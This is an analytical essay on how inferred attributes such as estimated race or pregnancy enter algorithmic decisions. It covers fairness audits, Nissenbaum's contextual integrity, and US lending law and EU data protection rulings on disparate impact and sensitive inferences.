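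The calculation assumes that surname and address are unrelated among people of the same race, but relatives often share a surname and live near each other. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025) describes one improvement that uses voter files to count surnames and locations together.

Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, tested how such estimates affect audits. They took about 1.85 million North Carolina voters who had reported their race and assigned each the average car insurance premium for their age, gender and ZIP code. They then estimated each voter's race from names and address, used the most probable group as the label, and compared the price gaps under the reported and estimated labels.

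Xin and colleagues report 73.9% accuracy for Black voters, but this is the share of people *labelled* Black who were Black. Of the Black voters in the data, the method correctly labelled about 65% and labelled 32% as White.

Because of such errors, the group labelled Black includes some White people and the group labelled White includes many Black people, so the measured gap between their averages tends to shrink. By self-reported race, Black voters' premiums were $2.66 a month higher than White voters'. Xin and colleagues calculated that this mixing alone would reduce the gap to $1.71.

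The gap they actually measured with estimated race was $3.42, larger than the real one. The method tends to assign people to the largest group in their area, so its errors weren't random. A White person in a mostly Black ZIP code is more likely to be labelled Black, and premiums in this dataset depended heavily on ZIP code. After the researchers controlled for age, gender and neighbourhood conditions, the estimated gap for Black voters was still too large ($2.27 instead of $1.74), while the gaps for the other groups were close to the real ones. These premiums are averages for a standard driver, so the sizes of the gaps may not carry over to real insurance prices. But the study is good evidence that an auditor can't assume errors in estimated race only hide discrimination.

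Under a 2023 draft of Colorado's insurance regulation, insurers would estimate race in this way and examine individual variables only if they found a statistically significant gap above a set size. An error in the estimates could start or prevent that examination before any reviewer is involved.

Sharma proposes lowering the threshold to allow for imperfect estimates. Suppose a group makes up half the population, and the estimates give every member a probability of 0.9 and every non-member 0.1. A region where 95% of people are members will appear to have 86%, so the threshold should drop from 0.95 to 0.86. This correction works only if the errors are unrelated to the feature being tested. It fails for ZIP codes, which are among the features that most need testing, because the method uses people's addresses to estimate their race. Xin and colleagues' results suggest that it could also fail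 for other features that vary by neighbourhood, such as income.

*Estimating Racial Disparities When Race Is Not Observed* (McCartan, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) offers a better correction, which reduced the error by up to 84% in estimates of racial differences in party registration among North Carolina voters. But the method assumes that surnames are unrelated to the outcome among people with the same race, location and other recorded characteristics, so someone still has to judge whether that is plausible.

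### Explanations accepted in advance

The Colorado draft also lets insurers control for policy type, amount of cover, age, gender and tobacco use before they look for a racial gap. According to Xin and colleagues, the American Council of Life Insurers proposed an alternative in 2024 that would allow more flexibility in choosing these controls and would also control for the output of the insurer's model. A racial gap already present in the model's output would then count as explained, and only gaps beyond it would remain to investigate.

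Two theories of fairness make this kind of advance acceptance explicit. One comes from Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*. It requires decision systems to treat similar people similarly, and takes as an input a *similarity metric*, which assigns a distance to every pair of people for a particular task. The decision rule gives each person a probability of each outcome. For any two people x and y, it has to satisfy

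D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

where d is the distance between the people and D is the difference between their probabilities. If two applicants are 0.1 apart and one has a 70% chance of approval, the other's chance must be between 60% and 80%. If they are 0 apart, their chances have to be equal, so a bank couldn't treat them differently because of their postcodes. A rule that gives everyone the same chance always satisfies the condition. The software therefore searches for the rule that best serves the company's aims within these limits.

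All the judgment about relevance goes into the metric. A lender can treat large and small families differently only if the metric places them far apart for credit. Dwork and colleagues want the metric to be public and open to revision, and they imagine a regulator imposing it or a civil rights organisation proposing it. They admit that obtaining one is among the hardest parts of their approach. They mention credit scores as an existing metric, but a lender that used these scores would again be accepting whatever had shaped them.

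*Machine learning fairness notions* (2020), a survey, illustrates the difficulty with job applicants who have the same experience but different degrees. If one has a bachelor's and the other a master's, an employer would have to put a number on how different that makes them. Comparisons across groups are even harder, and Dwork and colleagues expect them to require human insight. The mapping that paired Yahya with an "equivalent" woman raised the same problem on a small scale. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) suggests asking a panel of experts to score only a small sample of pairs. This is more practical, but it can't guarantee fairness for every pair.

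In the other theory, the judgment is part of a causal diagram. Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, draw arrows from each cause to its effects and trace how a protected attribute could influence a decision. They call a variable *resolving* if the attribute influences it in a way "that we accept as non-discriminatory". A decision shows unresolved discrimination if any path of arrows leads from the attribute to the decision without passing through a resolving variable.

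Their example is admissions at Berkeley, where women had a lower overall admission rate than men but applied to more competitive departments. As an invented illustration, suppose one department admits 60% of applicants and another admits 20%, regardless of gender. If 80 of 100 men apply to the first and 80 of 100 women apply to the second, the university admits 52 men and 28 women. Someone who accepts department choice as a resolving variable will find no discrimination. Someone who thinks schools or departments steered women away from the first department may reject that variable and so find unresolved discrimination in the same figures.

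Even people who agree on the resolving variables may disagree about the causal diagram. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that two different diagrams can produce identical data. In one, the attribute influences the best possible prediction only through the resolving variable, while in the other it also influences the prediction by another route. No test that relies only on the data can always tell them apart, so someone has to argue for one diagram. Kilbertus and colleagues name this as a limit of their approach, which they didn't test on real decisions.

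They also describe two defaults. A sceptic treats every path from the attribute to the decision as suspect unless a resolving variable blocks it. The "benevolent" view allows every path except those through variables that someone has labelled as proxies, and in this theory that label is a judgment as well as a measurement. The choice of default therefore determines whether paths through variables that nobody has considered are suspect or allowed. Niki Kilbertus's thesis, *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021), treats these "deliberate judgment calls" as central to the proposal.

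### Judging in advance or judging each witness

Judging in advance lets a regulator publish a metric or a list of resolving variables, which critics can dispute before anyone knows which companies or applicants it will favour. The same rule then applies to every model. A reviewer sees a witness only after the company has built the model. By then the company may know how much accuracy it would lose by changing the model, which could make an excuse more attractive.

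But people can only judge in advance what they can foresee. In the census experiment, a proxy combining age, sex and capital losses appeared after retraining, and it is hard to imagine anyone listing that combination beforehand. Labels for whole variables are also crude. The number of children in a family may bear on how large a loan it can afford, so a lender might reasonably declare that variable resolving. But Datta and colleagues objected to one branch of a model that used the same fact to decide who saw credit card advertisements. A reviewer who has the witness can approve one use and reject the other.

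Kilbertus and colleagues acknowledge that a fuller treatment would judge every path to the decision separately, but they call this "tedious in practice". Reviewing witnesses takes less work because reviewers see only the uses that pass the thresholds, so it also relies on judgments made in advance.

The two approaches also differ in how easily someone can discover a mistake. If a reviewer wrongly approves a witness, another reviewer can go back to the expression and its scores. But if someone wrongly declares department choice to be resolving, the analysis never flags the Berkeley figures.

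## How can social norms show whether a use is appropriate?

A reviewer who has a witness still needs a standard to judge it by. In their case studies, Datta and colleagues mostly asked whether the information was relevant to the decision. But relevance can't explain why customers object when a shop guesses that they are pregnant, since pregnancy is relevant to selling baby products. *Contextual integrity*, a theory of privacy developed by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, offers a fuller standard. It holds that information should flow according to the norms of the social setting it comes from. For example, tenants lose no privacy when they give landlords details of their finances, because people expect this when someone rents a home.

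Nissenbaum (2004) wrote *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* to explain what is wrong with surveillance in public places, a problem that earlier theories of privacy handled badly. Her account relies on norms of appropriateness, which determine what information fits a setting, and norms of distribution, which determine where that information may go next. Zimmer (2005), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)*, gives the example of medicine, where it is appropriate to share details of one's physical condition but not one's salary.

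### Five parameters

Nissenbaum's later work describes each flow of information more precisely. In *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019), a privacy norm has five parameters:

- **Subject:** the person the information is about, such as a patient.
- **Sender:** whoever passes it on, such as the same patient.
- **Recipient:** whoever receives it, such as a doctor.
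- **Information type:** what it concerns, such as symptoms.
- **Transmission principle:** the condition under which it flows, such as confidentiality.

The sender, recipient and subject are identified by role as well as by name. For example, it matters that a recipient is a doctor because people generally know roughly what doctors do and what they owe their patients.

The transmission principle is the least familiar parameter. Consent is one example, but *Privacy in Context*, Nissenbaum's 2010 book, also lists need, entitlement, compulsion, reciprocity and sale. A street camera that records only what any passer-by could see involves the same subject and information type, but it removes reciprocity, because people can look back at a passer-by but not at whoever is watching the recording.

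A description of an information flow is ambiguous if it leaves out a parameter. "The hospital shared a patient's diagnosis" could refer to a message to a specialist or a sale to an advertiser. Nissenbaum accepts that designers can hold some parameters constant in a closed setting, as long as they watch for changes in that setting. An app for friends, for instance, might require the subject's consent for every flow.

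### When a flow breaks a norm

Breaking a norm does not settle the matter. *Privacy in Context* treats it as a *prima facie* violation, meaning that the new practice is presumed wrong unless someone can show that it is morally better than the old one. The evaluation has three layers:

1. **Interests.** Who gains and who loses?
2. **Ethical and political values.** What happens to fairness, autonomy, freedom and the balance of power?
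3. **The purposes and values of the setting.** Does the flow help or hinder what the setting is for?

Only the third layer is unique to this theory. Suppose an employer wants access to medical records so that it can hire healthy people. One could weigh the employer's interests against the patients', but Nissenbaum adds that patients who fear this access may lie to their doctors or avoid them, which would undermine healthcare and could endanger other people's health.

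The same reasoning can go against the person the information is about. A doctor who reports a contagious disease to public health officials breaks confidentiality, perhaps against the patient's wishes. But the report helps contain the disease, which is one of the purposes of healthcare.

*Privacy in Context / Interactive Glossary*, by Nissenbaum and Shvartzshnaider, turns the theory into a procedure. If the flow conforms to the setting's norms, the analysis ends. If it breaches a norm, or if no norm covers it, the reviewer goes on to the evaluation.

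### An inference that nobody sent

The five parameters fit an inference less easily than a message from one person to another. Target's customers gave it records of their purchases, as customers do in any shop, but nobody told it which of them were pregnant. Target inferred that from the records. Each flow was ordinary, yet Target ended up with information that its customers had not expected it to have.

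Nissenbaum compares this to a food chain, in which "higher-order" data, such as pregnancy, is inferred from "lower-order" data, such as purchases of lotion. Companies tend to assume that norms travel up the chain, so anyone entitled to the purchase records is also entitled to whatever they reveal. Common sense suggests that norms should travel down instead, so if pregnancy is private, purchases of vitamins and lotion should be too.

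Nissenbaum rejects both as general rules. A company's technical ability to derive one fact from another doesn't determine which norms apply to the result. If the norms let Facebook learn a user's sexual orientation only when the user posts it, inferring it from the user's friends is still a prima facie violation. Similarly, people may give a fitness app their weight and habits without accepting that it may use them to predict heart disease, which they would expect to discuss under medical confidentiality.

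The danger of what can be derived from data sometimes justifies restricting the data itself. Nissenbaum compares such data to ammonium nitrate, a fertiliser that people have used in bombs. In 2011, American officials proposed requiring anyone who bought more than a set amount to register, but they did not try to ban it. Nobody argued that a bomb was acceptable because each ingredient was harmless.

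One answer is to treat the inference as a new flow and judge it separately. In Target's case, the subject is the customer, the recipient is Target, the information type is pregnancy and the transmission principle is something like "derived without her knowledge". The sender is harder to identify. It could be the customer, who revealed the fact unwittingly, or Target's analysts, but neither fits well. The recipient, information type and transmission principle are still enough to show what has changed.

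Contextual integrity can apply to inferred information, because pregnancy, for example, is just as meaningful when a retailer infers it as when a customer announces it. *What's Privacy Good For?* (2025) therefore goes too far in objecting that the theory covers only meaningful data, such as a person's age, and so can't explain violations that involve inferred information. The theory's real gap concerns the raw data from which attributes are inferred. Nissenbaum concedes that people have no norms about what she calls *data primitives*, such as the electrical pulse of a mouse click or the readings from a phone's motion sensor. A manufacturer of smart lighting told researchers that privacy was irrelevant to its product because it recorded only temperature, light and motion, but those readings can reveal where people are in a building.

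Some chains of inference also end in a category with no familiar name. Data brokers invented the category "rural everlasting" for older, less educated rural people with low net worth. Nissenbaum would judge its use the same way as the use of a natural category such as heart disease, because both are used to single people out for different treatment. But nobody is likely to put "rural everlasting" on a list of protected information types, so automated detection would probably miss it.

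Engelmann and Nissenbaum (2025) argue in *Countering Privacy Nihilism* that many AI inferences are weaker than they look. They are replying to scholars who have concluded that AI can infer "everything from everything", so the type of information no longer matters. To predict political orientation, for instance, researchers typically collect the profiles of social media users who have stated their politics, train a model on the rest of those profiles, and apply it to everyone else. The data are convenient, but nobody has explained how they relate to political orientation. A reviewer should therefore check what a score labelled "depression risk" measures before deciding who may use it.

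This reply works better for contested concepts than for simpler ones. The language models that read résumés from Singapore, for example, inferred the intended ethnicity almost perfectly. Even a poor inference can harm people if a company acts on it. Besides pointing to inaccuracy, Engelmann and Nissenbaum argue that privacy rules should never have depended on the type of data alone.

### Restricting flow or restricting use

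Datta and colleagues instead restrict only how a retailer uses health information, because nobody can enforce a norm against the retailer obtaining information it can infer from purchase records.

The two approaches give different results for a retailer that calculates a pregnancy score for every customer and stores the scores but never acts on them. The retailer complies with a restriction on use, because the scores affect no decision. Under contextual integrity, the retailer already has information that it shouldn't have under the norms.

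They also differ in how easily they handle a retailer that advertises to anyone who buys prenatal vitamins or scent-free lotion. This is plainly proxy use. It is less clear that information about pregnancy has flowed, because the rule never labels anyone as pregnant and no employee needs to think about pregnancy. Nissenbaum notes that machine learning can single people out in this way without using a recognisable concept, but leaves the problem for others.

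One objection to the unused score is that it gives the retailer power. *Helen Nissenbaum on Regulating Data Collection and Use* (Schneier, 2016) describes a lecture in which Nissenbaum used the political philosopher Philip Pettit's idea of domination, which depends on how far one party is *able* to interfere in another's affairs. A retailer with a list of pregnant customers has that ability even if it behaves well, and a future owner might behave badly. *Deregulating Collection* (Nissenbaum, 2017) challenges the idea that limits on use could replace limits on collection.

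The case for restricting use is mainly practical. Landau (2015) argues that telling people about data collection makes little sense when the data are collected in huge numbers of tiny pieces, and that asking for consent is unrealistic when people would face so many complicated decisions. Restrictions on use also apply to inferences that nobody foresaw when the data were collected.

The disagreement has narrowed. Nissenbaum reports that Anupam Datta, who helped create the use-privacy theory, urged her to add use as a sixth parameter because American health and financial privacy rules often refer to it, and by 2019 she was "increasingly persuaded". A company that may not receive certain data from another company can sometimes buy that company, but a rule about use would still apply after the takeover. *Beyond Disclosure* (2026), which applies contextual integrity to the memory of AI systems,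 likewise holds that a reviewer has to ask whether anyone later drew inferences from the information or used it in another setting.

A reviewer can combine the approaches by using software to search for uses and then judging each one with the help of norms about information flows. But someone would have to look separately for scores that a company stores but does not use, because the software would not flag them.

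### Postpartum depression, used in three ways

Horvitz and Mulligan (2015), in *Data, privacy, and the greater good*, describe a finding that changes in new mothers' activity and language on Facebook could help predict postpartum depression. This inference could do a lot of good, because postpartum depression is serious and hard to catch early. Unless a woman has a history of depression, detection depends largely on her reporting it herself.

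Suppose a social media platform calculates this risk and considers three uses for it. The table compares an invented version of each use with the original post.

| Parameter | Original post | Offering help | Targeting advertising | Setting insurance prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | New mother | New mother | New mother | New mother |
| Sender | New mother | Platform | Platform | Platform |
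| Recipient | Her friends | New mother | Advertiser | Insurer |
| Information type | Life with a baby | Risk of depression | Risk of depression | Risk of depression |
| Transmission principle | Shared freely among friends | In confidence, if she has opted in | Sold without her knowledge | Sold without her knowledge |

A mother who tells her friends about a bad night isn't reporting symptoms, so all three uses depart from the norms of the original post and go on to the evaluation.

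**Offering help.** The message may help the mother get treatment sooner, which is a purpose of healthcare, but much depends on who receives it. Horvitz and Mulligan describe a British suicide-prevention app that scanned people's tweets for signs of a crisis and alerted their followers. Critics warned that it would point stalkers and bullies towards vulnerable people. About 1,200 people signed a petition against it, and the app closed. Its purpose was as good as the platform's, but its alerts went to the wrong people. A private message to a mother who has asked for the service avoids that problem. If the platform analysed every mother's posts without asking, some might stop confiding in their friends, which would damage the setting that the posts came from.

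When an inference about a mother's illness is used to target advertising, the advertiser gains, and the mother might too if the advertisement is for a good local therapist. If it is for an untested supplement, the advertiser is exploiting her illness. In both cases, she has not agreed to let a company know about her illness. Nissenbaum points to evidence that targeted advertising can make consumers trust online commerce less, so the practice may harm commerce as well as the mother.

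**Setting insurance prices.** An insurer wants prices that match its costs, and low-risk customers might pay less. But the mother would pay more because she had been open with her friends, and other women could learn to hide their distress, online or even from their doctors. Whether the use serves or undermines the purposes of insurance depends on whether one thinks insurance should charge each person according to risk or spread the cost of bad luck.

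Errors also have different consequences in each case. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 mothers are depressed, and that the model flags 70 of them along with 90 of the others. Then 90 of the 160 women it flags are not depressed. If the platform is offering help, those 90 women get a message they don't need, but if an insurer has bought the scores, they pay more because of an illness they don't have.

Given the facts assumed here, the offer of help seems acceptable, the insurance pricing seems hard to defend, and the advertising is probably inappropriate unless the mother has agreed to it. Relevance alone would not distinguish these uses, because the risk of depression is relevant to all three.

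The use parameter matters because the five parameters can be identical in two cases that differ only in purpose. Suppose the platform instead keeps the score to itself and shows the mother an advertisement on a company's behalf. The company learns nothing about her unless she clicks on it. The platform has derived the same fact about the same person as it would to offer help, and it shows something only to her. One could write the purpose into the transmission principle ("only to offer her help"), but that would add a use parameter under another name.

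Much of the judgment in this example also depends on facts outside the witness. A witness might include a combination of late-night activity and certain words, but someone has to establish separately who receives the output, what they have promised and whether the mother agreed.

### Norms written as logic

When a norm is precise enough, software can check whether a flow of information obeys it. In *Privacy and Contextual Integrity*, Barth, Datta and colleagues (2006) wrote such norms in temporal logic, a formal language that can express what must happen before or after an event. They used it to express rules from American laws on health information, financial information and children's online privacy.

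Nissenbaum quotes one health rule as an illustration. A hospital or other covered organisation may disclose a patient's psychotherapy notes to the patient only if the patient's psychiatrist has approved. In simplified notation, the rule is

send(h, p, notes about p) → earlier: approve(psychiatrist of p, disclosure to p)

where h is the organisation and p is the patient. The left side gives the sender, recipient, subject and information type. The right side gives the transmission principle. If a hospital's log shows that it sent the notes on Tuesday and the psychiatrist approved on Wednesday, the software reports a violation.

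Barth and colleagues distinguish positive norms, which permit a flow under certain conditions, from negative norms, which forbid it unless a condition holds. A flow must satisfy at least one positive norm and every negative norm that applies. For instance, a positive norm might allow hospitals to give patients their own records, while the rule above is a negative norm that adds a condition for psychotherapy notes.

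The logic covers only part of the theory. It can check whether a flow conforms to a norm, but not whether the norm is good or whether a breach serves the purposes of healthcare. It may also miss a retailer that infers pregnancy from its own records, because a rule about sending applies only when there is a "send" event. Someone would have to add rules for inference and use.

Engineers may also simplify the theory to make it workable. *PerceptFence* (2026) describes a system that decides what an AI assistant can see while a user shares a screen. The system sorts content into categories and blocks the sensitive ones unless the session's policy allows them. It does not model senders, recipients or transmission principles. This is reasonable when the recipient is always the same assistant. But if an insurer and a doctor could both receive the output, a rule based only on content would allow it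 for both or block it for both.

### Norms measured by surveys

Laws contain only some norms, so researchers also ask people what they find acceptable. They usually build questions from the five parameters and vary one at a time. If people accept a fitness tracker sending heart rates to a doctor but not to an advertiser, and nothing else has changed, the recipient explains the difference in their answers.

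In *Learning Privacy Expectations by Crowdsourcing Contextual Informational Norms*, Shvartzshnaider and colleagues (2016) generated about 1,400 questions in this way and put them to more than 450 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They counted an information flow as a norm if a large enough majority approved, then translated the norms into logic so that software could check them for contradictions.

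Apthorpe and colleagues (2018), in *Discovering Smart Home Internet of Things Privacy Norms Using Contextual Integrity*, used the same approach for household devices. They surveyed 1,731 American adults about 3,840 different flows, in less than six hours and for about $2,800. As *PerceptFence* summarises the results, people's views about what a device may pass on depended on the recipient and the stated purpose. That is further support for including use, since the respondents cared about it. (Researchers have since tested language models on such norms too, as *IDP-Bench* (2026) does for information that concerns several people at once.)

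These surveys are good evidence that people's expectations are more detailed than a division into "sensitive" and "not sensitive" data. They are also quick enough for a company to run before launching a product. But the answers depend on how the question describes the information. Nissenbaum reports that people distinguish appropriate from inappropriate uses of location better when a survey names a place, such as a hospital, than when it mentions GPS coordinates, even though the coordinates are more precise. A survey about inferences therefore has to name the inferred attribute. Asking whether a platform may "analyse posts" would reveal little about whether people think it may estimate their risk of depression.

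An average can also hide the objections of the people who have the most at stake. Suppose 100 people rate a flow from −2 (completely unacceptable) to 2 (completely acceptable), and 90 choose 1 while ten choose −2. The average is 0.7, which looks like mild approval. If those ten are the only ones who have had postpartum depression, the average is a poor reason to go ahead. Breaking the results down by group would show the disagreement but would not resolve it.

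A survey measures what people currently expect or accept, so it helps compare an information flow with existing norms. It can also provide evidence about people's interests. But even unanimous approval would not be enough to justify a practice. The majority may be misinformed about it or may approve of something unfair to a minority, and the evaluation is partly meant to catch such cases.

### Where norms are a poor guide

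**Norms may be unjust.** *Privacy in Context* admits that a test that flags every departure from existing practice is "inherently conservative". *What's Privacy Good For?* objects that such a test can also miss harmful practices that have become normal. Nissenbaum replies that norms must be legitimate as well as established, and that an evaluator can assess an old norm using the same three layers as for a new practice. She gives old norms the benefit of the doubt because they may represent a settled compromise between many interests. She accepts that critics may find this naive, since practices often become established because they suit the powerful.

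The reply works for the theory but not quite for the published procedure, which ends as soon as a flow conforms. Many American insurers, for example, use customers' credit records to set prices, though some states forbid it. Where customers have come to expect this, a reviewer who followed the procedure literally would stop before asking whether the practice was fair. When a flagged use involves a protected information type, it would be safer for the reviewer to carry out the evaluation even if the flow conforms.

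**Norms may not exist yet.** A step counter can record features of a person's gait that reveal problems with muscles or joints, and no long-standing custom governs who may know about them. For such cases, Nissenbaum and Shvartzshnaider go straight to the evaluation. Nissenbaum argues that her theory does no worse here than any other account that relies on social norms. She may be right, but the reviewer then has only interests, values and purposes to consider, and the theory does not rank them. The sociologist James Rule criticises the theory's normative arguments in *Contextual Integrity and its Discontents* (2019), and one of the main complaints against the theory is that it does not give determinate answers. In the insurance example, two careful reviewers could reach opposite verdicts because they disagreed about what insurance is for. They could at least record the purpose they had assumed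 so that others could challenge it.

**Groups may disagree about the norms.** Users may see a social media platform as a place to talk with friends, while its owners also see it as an advertising business. A reviewer's verdict can depend on which setting they choose, because advertisers normally receive information in an advertising business but not in a conversation between friends. Benthall and Haynes (2019), in *Contexts are Political*, argue that established groups and their challengers compete over norms, and that companies bring economic power to the competition. They propose adding a theory of this competition to contextual integrity. That would help a reviewer see whose norm a company was relying on, but not decide whose should prevail. Nissenbaum acknowledges that a setting's purposes are often its most disputed feature.

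**Companies can change the norms they are judged by.** A platform might begin by showing a helpline to all new mothers, then show it only to those with high risk scores, then let a "wellness partner" pay for the space, and finally sell the scores. If users get used to each step before the next one, no single change differs much from what they expect. Nissenbaum hopes that well-established settings will resist such gradual change, but that depends on people noticing it.

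Nissenbaum's later proposals offer more protection. She argues that companies should open their inferences to inspection and have to show that the results cause no harm and meet people's expectations. A reviewer could also compare each new version with the original practice instead of the previous version. The evaluation also depends on more than expectations, since a mother who has grown used to the sale of her risk score still pays more for insurance.

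## What tests do laws set, and whom do they make responsible?

When two careful reviewers read a social norm differently, a law can sometimes settle the disagreement by setting the test, requiring someone to apply it first and letting someone else overrule them. But most laws that bear on inferred attributes were written before anyone could search a model for proxies, so a flag rarely matches the tests those laws set.

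### Business need in American lending

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 forbids American lenders to discriminate on grounds that include race, religion, sex, marital status and age. Regulation B contains the detailed rules. Until July 2026, it and its official commentary recognised disparate impact, which they called the "effects test". Under this test, a practice with a disparate impact could be unlawful even if the lender meant no harm, unless it met a "legitimate business need" that the lender could not reasonably achieve as well by less disparate means. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, from the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group that opposes the change, reproduces the old wording.

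A challenger first had to identify the practice and show that it harmed a protected group more than others. The lender could then show that the practice served a real need, such as predicting repayment. The lender could still lose if another practice, which lawyers call a *less discriminatory alternative*, would have served that need equally well with a smaller gap between groups.

The commentary's example was a minimum income requirement for an overdraft. This might turn away more women and minority applicants, but the lender could probably keep it if income had a demonstrable relationship to creditworthiness for that amount of credit. Datta and colleagues reasoned similarly when they accepted income as a proxy for health. The legal test was stricter than theirs, because a relevant factor could still fail if an alternative worked equally well.

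The words "as well" leave a lot to judgment, because Regulation B never set a limit on how much worse an alternative could be. Suppose a lender's model approves 60% of White applicants and 42% of Black applicants, and 4.0% of its borrowers default. A second model approves 59% and 50%, and 4.1% of its borrowers default. On a strict reading, the second model is no alternative because it loses slightly more money. On a looser reading, a tenth of a percentage point is too small to matter, and the lender breaks the law by keeping the first model.

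The lender applied this test first, when it chose a model. Federal agencies and rejected applicants could challenge the choice, and the courts made the final decision. A gap in outcomes triggered the process, so a lender that copied the masked retailer would have passed.

### What the April 2026 rule changed

On 22 April 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau published a rule, effective 21 July, that removed disparate impact from Regulation B. The regulation now states that the Act does not provide for the effects test, and CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* says the amendments make lenders' obligations consistent with the statute. The bureau expects lenders' costs to fall. But according to *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, the bureau also acknowledged that some consumers may face reduced legal protections or greater barriers to credit.

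The regulation's new commentary still covers neutral criteria that function as proxies for protected characteristics, but only if someone designed or applied them with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging people on that basis. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel applied a similar test in its June opinion, *Whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act Creates Disparate-Impact Liability* (2026). Under the opinion, a lender intentionally discriminates if it chooses a neutral trait because it believes the trait will correlate with a protected one. The opinion borrows an example from the Supreme Court, in which an employer targets workers with a particular pension status on the assumption that they are older.

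So two lenders' models could contain identical witnesses with identical scores, and only the lender that chose its proxy on purpose would be breaking the rule. An investigator would need emails, design documents or testimony to tell them apart.

The law is less clear when a lender sees a flag but keeps the feature anyway. The lender knows the feature tracks race, but may be keeping it because it predicts repayment. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), a constitutional case about job preferences for veterans, the Supreme Court distinguished acting "because of" harm to a group from acting "in spite of" it. A court that applied this distinction to credit would probably excuse the lender. Still, the Office of Legal Counsel accepts that a disparate impact may sometimes suggest intentional discrimination, and a plaintiff could cite the ignored flag as part of the evidence.

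The legal dispute is about the wording of the Act, which forbids lenders to discriminate against applicants "on the basis of" protected characteristics. The Office of Legal Counsel reads that phrase as a reference to the lender's reasons. When the Supreme Court found disparate impact liability in employment, age and housing laws that did not mention it expressly, it relied on catch-all phrases such as "otherwise adversely affect", which the Act lacks. The office also argues that the threat of liability pushes companies to discriminate to even out their numbers, and that this raises constitutional concerns.

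According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy groups and private companies file lawsuit against revised ECOA rule* (2026), groups challenging the rule reply that "on the basis of" is itself the effects-based language the Court used in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), which established disparate impact in employment law. NCLC adds that agencies had read the Act this way for about 50 years, and that Congress amended it several times during that period without objecting.

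The missing catch-all phrase seems to be the strongest point for the new reading. But in 2018 the Office of Legal Counsel informally told the bureau that the old reading was reasonable. The office now says it is looking for the best reading, because the Supreme Court decided in 2024 that judges should no longer defer to an agency merely because its interpretation of an ambiguous law is reasonable. Under that ruling, judges don't have to defer to the bureau's new interpretation either.

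No court has yet settled the matter. In *National Fair Housing Alliance v. CFPB*, filed in Washington in May 2026, the plaintiffs include SolasAI, which sells software for finding less discriminatory models. The plaintiffs did not ask the judge to suspend the rule during the case, and Consumer Finance Monitor reports that written arguments run until 12 January 2027. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that a second lawsuit began in Massachusetts on 29 October.

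In August, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi also dealt with a disparate impact claim. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, had urged it to hold that the Act does not allow such claims. The Chamber's *Sixela Investment Group v. Hope Federal Credit Union* (2026) summarises a narrower holding, that the lower court did not abuse its discretion in granting summary judgment to the defendants. A holding in those terms leaves open whether the Act allows disparate impact claims.

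The effects test still applies under the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages, home equity loans and other credit connected with homes. The Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that the Act allows disparate impact claims. In January 2026, the housing department proposed repealing its own disparate impact regulation. Baker Donelson's *Disparate Impact Liability Is Top of Mind* explains that the department's position is that courts should interpret that liability. Repealing the regulation would not undo the Court's decision.

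For credit cards, car loans and personal loans, the legal test depends heavily on the state. NCLC lists California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York as having strong laws. New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders in writing that a decision with a disparate impact may be unlawful there. A lender that operates nationally may therefore still have to look for less discriminatory alternatives, whatever Regulation B requires.

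### When European law treats an inference as sensitive

European data protection law sets a test based on the kind of data used rather than the outcome. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives extra protection to "special categories" of data, including data that reveal ethnic origin, religion or political opinions and data about health or sexual orientation. Under Article 9, an organisation may process them only if an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent.

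The Court of Justice of the European Union decided in 2022 that the protection of sensitive data extends to facts that can be deduced. The case, C-184/20, concerned a Lithuanian anti-corruption law. The head of a body that received public money had to declare his interests, and an ethics commission published such declarations online, including the name of the person's spouse or partner. A reader can work out a person's likely sexual orientation from that name, so the Court held that publishing it counted as processing sensitive data.

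Two later rulings extended this idea. In a 2023 case about Meta, the Court held that Article 9 applies whether or not the revealed information is correct, and whether or not the company is trying to obtain it. In 2024, it held that online orders for pharmacy medicines are health data even if the medicines need no prescription and the customer might be buying them for someone else.

The 2024 ruling dealt with a case similar to that of the imaginary shop selling prenatal vitamins, although vitamins and lotion are not pharmacy medicines. On a broad reading, Article 9 would cover the shop's purchase records because of what they can reveal, even if the shop, like the harmless retailer, did not use them to pick out pregnant customers.

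Solove (2026), in *The AI Inference Problem in Privacy Law*, argues that inference makes the category of sensitive data nearly unworkable. Organisations keep finding new ways to infer sensitive facts from combinations of ordinary data, so it is nearly impossible to determine what belongs in the category. If the law ignores inferences, a shop can learn from a customer's lotion purchases a sensitive fact that it would need permission to ask about. But most data would count as sensitive if the law covered everything from which someone could infer a sensitive fact. Solove also points out that inference undermines consent, because the inferred facts go beyond what a company's privacy notice disclosed.

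As evidence, Solove cites a review of 327 studies of what people's data can reveal. He also cites research in which Facebook likes predicted race with 95% accuracy, political party with 85% and drug use with 65%. These percentages come from a 2013 study by Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel, which measured how often a model, shown one person from each of two groups, could tell which person belonged to which group. Guessing would score 50%, so the percentages are less impressive than they sound. This does little to weaken Solove's argument, because the Court of Justice does not require the inference to be correct.

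A law could avoid part of the problem by regulating what a system does with data instead of what the data might reveal. Solove's *Data Is What Data Does* (2024) proposed something similar, with regulation based on harm and risk. Under such a law, a regulator could use a witness as evidence, because it shows that a system relies on a sensitive fact and not merely that it could.

Wachter and Mittelstadt (2019) proposed another solution in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences*. In their view, European law controls the data that goes into an analysis much better than the conclusions that come out. They cite a 2014 ruling on residence permits, in which the Court of Justice held that applicants could see the personal data in an official's legal analysis but had no right to see the analysis itself.

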